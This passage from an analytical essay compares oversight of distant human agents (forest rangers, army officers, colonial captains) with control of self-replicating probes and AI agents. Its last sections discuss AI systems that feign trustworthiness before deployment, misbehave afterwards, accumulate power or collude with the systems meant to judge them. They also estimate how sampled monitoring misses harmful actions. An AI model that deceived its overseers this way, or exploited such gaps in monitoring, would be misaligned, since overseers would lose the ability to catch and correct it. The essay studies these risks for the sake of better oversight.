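The Service also shaped the rangers themselves, by picking men who seemed to fit and continuing to train them after they joined. Its first chief, Gifford Pinchot, had recruited very selectively and expected his foresters to follow a strict code of conduct. Frequent transfers limited drift, and they also made the Service the only continuity in the lives of rangers and their families, as Apple (1997) explains in *Changing Social and Legal Forces Affecting the Management of National Forests*. Marian Leisz, a forester's wife quoted by the Forest History Society (2018), remembered potluck picnics about once a month in summer, with the young men from the bunkhouses invited along.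 Other wives helped her settle in, and she came to think of the Service as a large extended family.

Kaufman called the result "voluntary conformity". Rangers felt they were using a great deal of discretion, yet their superiors generally approved of what they did. This would be expected if rangers and superiors judged alike, but also if the rangers had learned what an inspector would object to. The Service kept reading diaries and sending inspectors, so its success doesn't show that shared judgment can replace monitoring. A study of five rangers from one agency also can't show how much each method contributed. More than half a century later, Fleischman wrote in *Questioning Kaufman* (2017) that few researchers had tried to validate Kaufman's claims.

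### Orders that state a purpose

Armies have tried to rely on shared judgment in battle, where a plan may last only hours. Under mission command, an order states the purpose and limits of an operation and leaves the method to the subordinate. Army Press (2016) describes it as a philosophy that "decentralizes execution by providing clear intent". The directors' order to secure the harbor trade but start no war has the same form.

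The German army developed the idea in the early nineteenth century in response to Napoleon's faster and looser way of fighting. German commanders expected subordinates to act on their own judgment when a situation was unclear, and promised to support them if they acted in good faith. They also knew their subordinates personally and gave more latitude to those they trusted. The US Army added "commander's intent" to its main field manual in 1982. The 1993 edition required units two levels down to understand the intent, but did not discuss the trust and personal knowledge on which the German system rested. Such broad discretion remains unusual in government, and The American Interest attributes the American version to the importance and visibility of combat.

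Commanders find it hard to leave the method out of their intent statements. One American brigade commander, who was proud of his, wrote one that told each unit which hill to take, which enemy force to destroy and where to do it. If any of these tasks had become impossible, his subordinates would have had little to go on. Later, when a battalion commander asked what his unit was really for, the brigade commander told him to deal with one problem because another unit could not get through otherwise. That answer gave the battalion commander a reason he could still use after the plan failed.

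### A test of shared intent

Lawrence Shattuck, an army officer who taught at West Point, tested whether subordinates in four American battalions would act on their commander's intent when a plan broke down. Each battalion commander received an order to defend an area and prepare to counterattack, and had a week to write his own order, including a statement of intent. His four company commanders then had a week to write their own orders, which they explained to him in person.

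Shattuck then wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, the companies could no longer carry out their assigned tasks but could still serve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, they had finished their tasks easily and had to decide what to do next. Shattuck judged that the statement of intent contained enough information to choose a sensible response in both cases. The battalion commander said how he expected each company commander to respond. The company commanders, who didn't know the study was about intent, said what they would do.

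This produced 32 decisions, from 16 company commanders with two reports each. The battalion commanders judged that 17 of them, or 53 percent, matched their intent. Shattuck thought this too generous. In three of the 17, the company commander had misread the situation and reached the expected answer by accident. In another three, his decision differed substantially, but his superior accepted it because the general approach seemed right. That left 11 decisions, or 34 percent, that matched for the right reasons.

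The three accidental matches show the risk of judging agents by outcomes. A battalion commander who saw only the decisions would have concluded that these officers understood him, and might have given them more discretion next time.

The 34 percent figure is based on so few decisions that the true rate could easily be anywhere from 20 to 50 percent. Shattuck also had no comparison group that worked without a statement of intent, so his result doesn't show whether such statements help. And he used the battalion commander's answer as the standard, although a company commander who disagreed with it could have had the better plan.

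Most of the failures he described were failures of understanding. Unsuccessful company commanders generally didn't refer to the statement of intent. Some overlooked information about enemy units, and one ordered a move there was no time to make. A few would not act without more information. Others stuck to their assigned tasks even after an event elsewhere on the battlefield had put the larger aim at risk. In some cases the two levels of command also disagreed about the meaning of a standard term, as they might about a word like "delay". All of this can happen when commanders and subordinates share the same aims, so a commander who had chosen his subordinates only for their loyalty could have had the same results.

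Shattuck found no sign that company commanders did better if they had served longer under their battalion commanders, although their service ranged from a week to 21 months. But the Australian Army Research Centre maintains that mutual trust and understanding take time to develop. Sixteen officers are too few to rule out a moderate effect, but serving under a commander seems, on its own, to be a slow way to learn how he thinks.

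Shattuck proposed a more direct method, in which a commander and his subordinates separately reason aloud on video about situations where the plan has failed, then watch the recordings together to see where their reasoning differs. The participating battalion commanders said they had learned a great deal from the study, but Shattuck didn't test whether such sessions improve later decisions. The directors could do something similar before the captain sails by asking him what he would do if the harbor were full of refugees or a rival had already signed a treaty. His answers might also reveal that his aims differ from theirs, unless he knew which answers they wanted.

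Shattuck observed that officers practiced writing statements of intent at school but had almost no practice in interpreting one once events had made it out of date. Training also has to be kept up. The Forest Service continued to train, inspect and move its rangers throughout their careers, but a captain who must wait eight months for a reply relies mainly on the training he had when he sailed. Neither Kaufman's nor Shattuck's findings show how quickly that training would fade.

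Agents with a common purpose can also get in each other's way. In Israel's Sinai campaign of 1956, General Moshe Dayan gave his units an objective and a route, told them to reach the Suez Canal within 48 hours, and let them decide the rest. At one point a brigade stood watching while two others fought for an objective. Dayan later acknowledged that he had allowed too much independence. The brigade commanders all knew what he wanted, but they couldn't work out from that alone what the other brigades needed.

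### When similar agents are wrong together

The closer agents come to judging alike, the less they can correct each other. If two reviewers each accept 30 percent of bad projects, both must approve, and their mistakes are independent, only 9 percent of bad projects get through. If training has taught them to judge every project the same way, 30 percent get through. The directors face the same risk if they choose inspectors who think like the governor.

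Agreement between reports also becomes weaker evidence. Suppose *n* captains each estimate the size of an enemy fleet. Their errors have variance *σ*², and a share *ρ* of it comes from an assumption they all learned in training. The variance of their average estimate is:

*σ*²(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

If ten captains share no assumption, the variance of their averaged reports is a tenth of the variance for one captain. If a shared assumption accounts for half of the variance, averaging ten reports reduces it only to 55 percent, and averaging a thousand would still leave it above 50 percent. Directors who treated ten matching reports as ten separate observations would be much too confident.

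The Forest Service shows how a shared outlook can diverge from the principal's aims. In the 1960s and 1970s, Congress passed laws that required the Service to give more attention to wildlife, wilderness and public opinion. Yet researchers who surveyed 400 district rangers in 1981 concluded that their values resembled those of the forests' commercial users and were "strongly at odds with their environmental constituency". They blamed the practices Kaufman had described, including recruiting mainly from one profession and promoting from within, and expected little change.

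In 1990, Brown and Harris asked rangers and their superiors, the forest supervisors, thirteen of the same questions (*The United States Forest Service*, 1992). The table gives the average answers to four of them, on a scale from 1 (favorable) to 5 (unfavorable).

| Proposal for the national forests | Rangers, 1981 | Rangers, 1990 | Supervisors, 1981 | Supervisors, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produce more wood | 2.35 | 3.91 | 2.21 | 3.99 |
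| Develop livestock forage | 2.23 | 3.06 | 2.11 | 3.01 |
| Use herbicides on brush | 1.96 | 3.02 | 1.82 | 3.40 |
| Develop land for recreation | 2.13 | 1.77 | 1.81 | 1.60 |

Rangers' and supervisors' opinions on wood production reversed within nine years. Brown and Harris found no statistically significant difference between the two ranks on any question in either year. The Service's methods may have kept its officers' views alike, but they did not stop those views from changing.

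New recruits can't account for much of the change, because the rangers of 1990 had an average of about twenty years' service. But the surveys did not follow individuals, so we can't tell whether many officers changed their minds or the Service promoted people with different views. Averages can also be similar despite disagreement within each rank.

Common training can create loyalties that compete with loyalty to the principal, as when an accomplice at army headquarters warned the Kwantung Army's plotters that a general was on his way to stop them. The conflict was milder in the Forest Service. Apple reports that loyalty to the agency was among the values the Service rewarded most, and that too much loyalty discouraged people from questioning decisions. Environmental law had largely forced the Service to hire wildlife and fisheries biologists, who often challenged its traditions. Colleagues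 sometimes regarded these challenges as disloyal, but on these questions the biologists were probably closer than those colleagues to what Congress now wanted.

Kaufman had seen the danger early. In a later reflection that *Kaufman's Paradox* quotes, he compared the Service's methods to a kind of brainwashing and said its success seemed to contain "the seeds of its own ultimate undoing". He had expected the Service to be outraged, but for a long time hardly anyone noticed that part of his book.

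## Where oversight at a distance stops working

A Forest Service inspector could visit a ranger whose judgment had strayed, and the directors of a trading company could recall a governor, even if the letter took four months. Both methods can fail if the correction arrives too late to be useful, if the principal doesn't know who the agent is, or if she can't recognize bad work or can't do anything about it.

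### When the answer comes too late

A radio signal between Earth and Mars takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes, depending on the planets' positions, so a message and its reply take 6 to 44 minutes. That is too slow to steer a landing, because the descent takes only about seven minutes. When Mars is eleven light minutes away, the craft has been on the ground for four minutes by the time Earth learns that it has entered the atmosphere. But most other decisions can wait an hour. A government on Earth could overrule the head of a Martian settlement the same afternoon, so for most purposes it could oversee the settlement much more closely than Amsterdam could oversee Batavia.

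The nearest star to the Sun is a little over four light years away, so the reply time is more than eight years. The earlier comparison of bias with reply time implies that a reasonably loyal agent there should decide almost everything himself.

Messages travel much faster than spacecraft. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, considers self-replicating probes, machines that would mine an asteroid or moon and build copies of themselves to fly on to other stars. He assumes that stars are five light years apart and that a probe travels at 1 percent of the speed of light, so each trip takes 500 years. A correction sent a year after launch would reach the probe in less than four days. The senders could revise its orders many times on the way, which no trading company could do for a ship at sea. After the probe arrives, it would wait ten years for the answer to each question,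 and a probe 200 light years away would wait 400 years.

By then, the people reading the report would not be the ones who gave the order, and they might want something else. There may also be no principal left to read it. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, points out that such probes could continue their mission even if the society that built them had died.

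### Whether distant settlements would fight

Human settlers could also stop being agents of anyone on Earth. In Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018), the philosopher Émile Torres argues that new species would evolve on each new planet, as they do on islands, and that spreading through space could make humanity's annihilation more likely. Torres drew on the political scientist Daniel Deudney's book *Dark Skies*. According to *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney*, Deudney argues that geography would make a common government impossible and that settlers' values and bodies would diverge, partly because they would have to adapt biologically to survive. He expects these differences to fuel conflict, with Earth especially exposed because its strong gravity makes it easy to attack and hard to defend.

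Cirkovic (2018), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls Torres's picture Hobbesian, after Hobbes, who thought that people without a common ruler live in fear of one another. He finds it "largely flawed and unpersuasive" and worries that such arguments could delay or prevent human flourishing in space. An article in The Space Review compares Deudney's six main threats with and without settlements, and objects that Deudney never does so. The comparison is reasonable to ask for, because a danger that exists anyway is not a reason to avoid settling space.

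The forecast of divergence is better supported than the forecast of war, because groups can grow apart through separation and time alone, while a war also needs a motive and a way to reach the enemy. At Kowald's speeds, a fleet would arrive five centuries after it left, and he treats more distant star systems as less of a military threat. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) argues, however, that two civilizations face a prisoner's dilemma if they know nothing about each other and expect to meet only once, and that each then does better by attacking first. But settlements from the same planet that had exchanged messages for centuries would know a good deal about each other. On these arguments, the risk of war may be greater within the solar system, where settlements are close enough to attack each other, although they are also close enough to negotiate.

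### When later punishment still deters

A court-martial could deter a naval captain, and a boycott a Maghribi agent, because each expected to deal again with people who could hurt him. A short calculation shows how far this reaches. Let *G* be what an agent gains from an offense, *P* the penalty, *r* the chance that the principal can ever impose it, and *s* the weight he gives to next year compared with this year. A penalty *t* years away deters him if:

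*r* *s*ᵗ *P* > *G*

Suppose the penalty is ten times the gain and *s* is 0.9, as it was for a Maghribi agent in good standing. If the agent is certain to come home, the threat deters him on postings of up to nearly 22 years. If he has only an even chance of coming home, it deters him for up to about 15 years. If he will never return and has left nothing behind, *r* is zero and no penalty is large enough to deter him.

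The principal can keep some hold over an agent who stays away, for example through the agent's family, property or need for supplies. Good opportunities to launch from Earth to Mars come about every 26 months, and a settlement that depends on Earth for spare parts would have reason to fear a launch window in which Earth sent nothing. Once the settlement can make its own parts, Earth loses that hold, even though messages travel as fast as before. A self-replicating probe would need nothing from home from the start, so its builders would have to rely on limits that operate without them, such as permission that expires unless they renew it.

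### Agents that copy themselves

Kowald suggests that copying errors explain why no extraterrestrial probe seems to have reached our solar system, although self-replicating probes could fill the galaxy within a few million years. Machines cut, weld and measure with limited accuracy, so a probe comes out slightly worse than its design. It then uses its slightly faulty tools to build the next probe. This can happen without any damage to the software.

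In his model, each replication preserves a share *q* of the probe's ability to function. After *n* generations, what remains is:

*S*(*n*) = *q*ⁿ

This has the same form as Williamson's model of control loss. Worse probes also take longer to build a copy:

*T*(*n*) = *k* / (*S*(*n*) − *S*d)

Here *S*d is the level at which replication stops altogether, and *k* sets the overall speed. Kowald supposes that each generation loses 5 percent of its function, that replication stops at 10 percent, and that the first replication takes 500 years. His formulas then give these results:

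| Generation | Distance from home (light years) | Remaining function | Years to build a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 95% | 500 |
| 10 | 50 | 60% | 850 |
| 20 | 100 | 36% | 1,600 |
| 30 | 150 | 21% | 3,700 |
| 40 | 200 | 13% | 14,900 |

The probes cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years and take another 114,000 to cover the next 100. They break down after 45 generations and never get beyond 225 light years.

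The breakdown follows from the assumption that *q* is below one. Kowald calls this a toy model and agrees that a probe could avoid the problem, because living cells do. Ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, also make the proteins for new ribosomes, but their error rate normally settles at a stable level.

Defects level off if each generation of probes corrects a share of those it inherits, but keep growing if it adds to them. As a simplified example, suppose each generation adds new defects in 1 percent of its parts. If it also passes on 80 percent of the defects it inherited, the share of defective parts settles at 5 percent. If inherited defects instead grow by a tenth each generation, because defective tools make more defective parts, about 98 percent of the parts are defective after 25 generations.

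To keep inherited defects shrinking, a probe needs a standard that doesn't come from its parent. In reply to Kowald, Ellery proposes precision measurement and calibration. A probe could, for example, check its tools against a wavelength of light, which is the same at every star, so that it doesn't inherit its parent's measurement errors. Similarly, a captain who reads the directors' own letter avoids any errors in the governor's summary.

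More importantly, Kowald claims that nobody would want a probe that copies itself indefinitely. Quality control takes time and equipment. Even without errors, a probe would need about 40,000 years to reach a star 200 light years away, and he guesses that intelligent beings live a few thousand years at most, so they would choose a faster, less accurate design. Ellery's work suggests one answer, that the senders pay only for the first probe. Kowald's explanation also has to hold for every civilization, because a single one that preferred durable probes could fill the galaxy.

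### Errors in the instructions

Damage to the software is a separate danger. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that a wise civilization would never build self-replicating probes, because a mutated one might destroy its makers or turn all the matter in the galaxy into copies of itself. Wiley thinks error correction solves this problem. Frank Tipler had already suggested building in restrictions that would prevent any mutated probe from working, and Wiley adds that a simple checksum might be enough. A checksum is a number calculated from a file, and it almost always changes if the file does.

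A 64-bit checksum misses only about one in 18 billion billion random errors. Wiley estimates that exploring the galaxy would take about 100 billion replications, one for each star. Even if every copy contained an error, the chance that any of them would pass the check is about one in 180 million. But this assumes the checking equipment works, and each probe has to build that equipment too.

Wiley also compares probes with cells. A human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime as the mission has replications, and many people never get cancer. He infers that the risk of a runaway probe is about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer, before counting any safeguards engineers could add. The inference holds only if copying a probe is no more likely to go wrong than a cell division, and he has no evidence for that. One runaway probe could also do far more damage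 than one tumor.

Ellery recommends several layers of error-correcting code and a limit on the number of generations, like the limit on how often many human cells can divide. With a limit of twenty generations, Kowald's probes would stop 100 light years from home without anyone having to send a message. The limit also protects the builders against other mistakes, as long as the generation counter is copied correctly.

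Even a perfectly copied instruction can be wrong for the place where a probe uses it. Suppose the builders want to protect alien life. All the life they know of exists under an atmosphere, so they write, "Mine only bodies without an atmosphere." The probe reaches an airless moon with an ocean full of life under its ice. The checksum confirms that the instruction is intact, and the probe starts mining. Every other probe with the same instruction would make the same mistake on a similar moon.

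The builders could let probes adapt their instructions, but they would then need a check that doesn't reject every change. They could also send an amendment, but the probe would have to tell it from a forgery. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese soldier on the Philippine island of Lubang, kept fighting for almost thirty years after the Second World War ended because he thought the messages telling him so were forged.

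Wiley hopes that probes will be intelligent enough to see the purpose behind an order. He argues that if we can't imagine a group of brilliant and wise human explorers becoming a cancer on the galaxy, we shouldn't fear it from probes. But his explorers are safe mainly because he assumes they are wise, and intelligence alone doesn't make an agent safe. Ishiwara planned the conquest of Manchuria with great skill, which made him harder to stop.

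### Whether agency theory rules out catastrophe

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has described a future in which AI systems gradually gain influence until people can no longer steer their own society. The economist Robin Hanson replied that this is an agency problem, and that research on such problems gives little reason to expect a disaster. Researchers usually measure the loss as agency rent, the extra benefit an agent gets from private information and imperfect supervision. Most models already assume perfectly rational agents, who are in effect infinitely clever, and the rents are modest. Hanson adds that rents aren't huge in models with less rational principals either.

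He gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers and doubts that the child would do worse with cleverer ones. Christiano answers that the child does worse when the neighboring king gets cleverer advisers too. Competition then forces the child to hand over more and more decisions that he can't understand.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the dispute in 2020 and concluded that existing theory gives little support to either side. Christiano's scenario requires only ordinary rents, which AI systems save up and later use to gain power. Agency models measure how much an agent can extract, but not what he does with it afterwards, even if an employee uses his wages to buy a gun and shoot his employer.

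They also considered sudden accidents, where an AI system does something harmful that nobody foresaw. Nearly all agency models exclude such accidents because they assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Suppose a principal believes that her agent can do a job well, for a gain of 10, or lazily, for a gain of 4. On that belief, she can't lose by hiring him. But if there is also a third action, unknown to her, with a loss of 1,000, then hiring a lazy agent loses on average once the chance that he takes it exceeds about 0.4 percent. The disagreement about AI is largely about the size of that chance, which can't be derived from the model.

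Hanson replied that ordinary agents surprise their principals too. He thinks anyone who expects much worse surprises from AI should build a model in which they occur. Carlier and Davidson had heard from economists that the conclusions of such models follow almost immediately from the assumptions, as they do in this example. Hanson is right that a gap in the theory is not evidence of catastrophe, but it isn't evidence of safety either.

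After an extensive search, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. They note that most models assume a legal system that enforces contracts. They think this assumption is reasonable while AI systems are about as capable as people, and they think people would quickly stop using systems they couldn't hold to an agreement. That prediction assumes people would notice in time and could still switch the systems off.

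### An agent more capable than its principal

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, are more optimistic about principal-agent theory. They argue that teams of AI agents, with a supervising agent as the principal, meet both of its conditions, hidden information and differing goals. Each agent has its own context and tools, its intentions are hard to read from its parameters, and its explanations may not match its actual reasoning. There would be little point in delegating if the supervisor had to inspect everything.

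In their terms, an AI system that secretly misbehaves after deployment is a case of moral hazard, and one that pretends to be trustworthy until deployment is a case of adverse selection. They propose borrowing economists' remedies, including bonuses, screening, audits and reputation. Much of their evidence that AI systems develop their own goals comes from simulated settings, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

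Rauba and colleagues' main example of a remedy contains a mistake. In it, a gold miner who works hard raises his chance of a $2,000 find from one third to two thirds. Otherwise he finds $500 worth. Hard work lowers his satisfaction by 10 units, and a wage raises it by the square root of the dollar amount. Rauba and colleagues say that a $100 bonus for a large find is enough to make him work. But hard work only raises his chance of getting those 10 units from one third to two thirds, so he would gain about 3 units on average and lose 10. The bonus would have to be $900, and his employer would then earn an average of $900, compared with $1,000 if she paid him nothing and let him shirk. Incentives can still work in other cases.

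The employer in this example can at least weigh the gold. If an agent designs a reactor that no person understands, she may not be able to tell whether the design is good, and then she can't make a bonus depend on its quality. Some of a capable agent's work is still easy to check, even when it is hard to do. A safe's combination may be very hard to find, for example, but anyone can check it by opening the door.

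The bonus also works only because the miner wants money and can't simply take it. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge it is unclear what a contract with a language model would be. A principal must be able to withhold something the agent wants, and an agent that can get it elsewhere has less reason to obey her.

People already rely on agents who know more than they do, such as doctors. A patient can't judge an operation, but other doctors can, and a court can act on what they say. If AI systems became more capable than every human expert, people would need other AI systems to judge their work. Those systems could collude with the one they were judging, or make the same mistakes because they had the same training.

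### Speed as a form of distance

An agent in the next room can also be too far away to oversee if it works fast enough. If an AI agent acts every five seconds and a person reviews its work every eight hours, the agent takes 5,760 actions between reviews. A captain who made one important decision a day would make about 240 while he waited eight months for a reply. Measured by actions between reviews, the AI agent is 24 times as far away as the captain, although most of its actions matter much less than his.

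Reviewing every action doesn't solve the problem. At ten seconds each, 5,760 actions take sixteen hours to check, twice as long as the agent took to perform them. Rauba and colleagues note more generally that monitoring stops being practical once it takes longer than the task. If the reviewer checks a random twentieth of the actions, she has only a 5 percent chance of seeing any particular bad one. And if one action in 10,000 is seriously harmful, the agent has about a 44 percent chance of taking at least one such action between reviews.

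OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that models working alone for long periods have more opportunities to take unwanted actions. It also reports that the company paused internal access to one such model, then restored limited access with closer monitoring.

This reviewer can shorten the distance by making the agent wait, unlike a principal whose agent is at another star. Suppose the agent must ask before any action it can't undo, and 1 percent of its actions are of this kind. In eight hours of work, it would make about 58 requests over 5,760 actions. If she takes five minutes to answer each one, the same work would take nearly thirteen hours. An automatic monitor could answer in seconds, but it would be another agent she has to trust.
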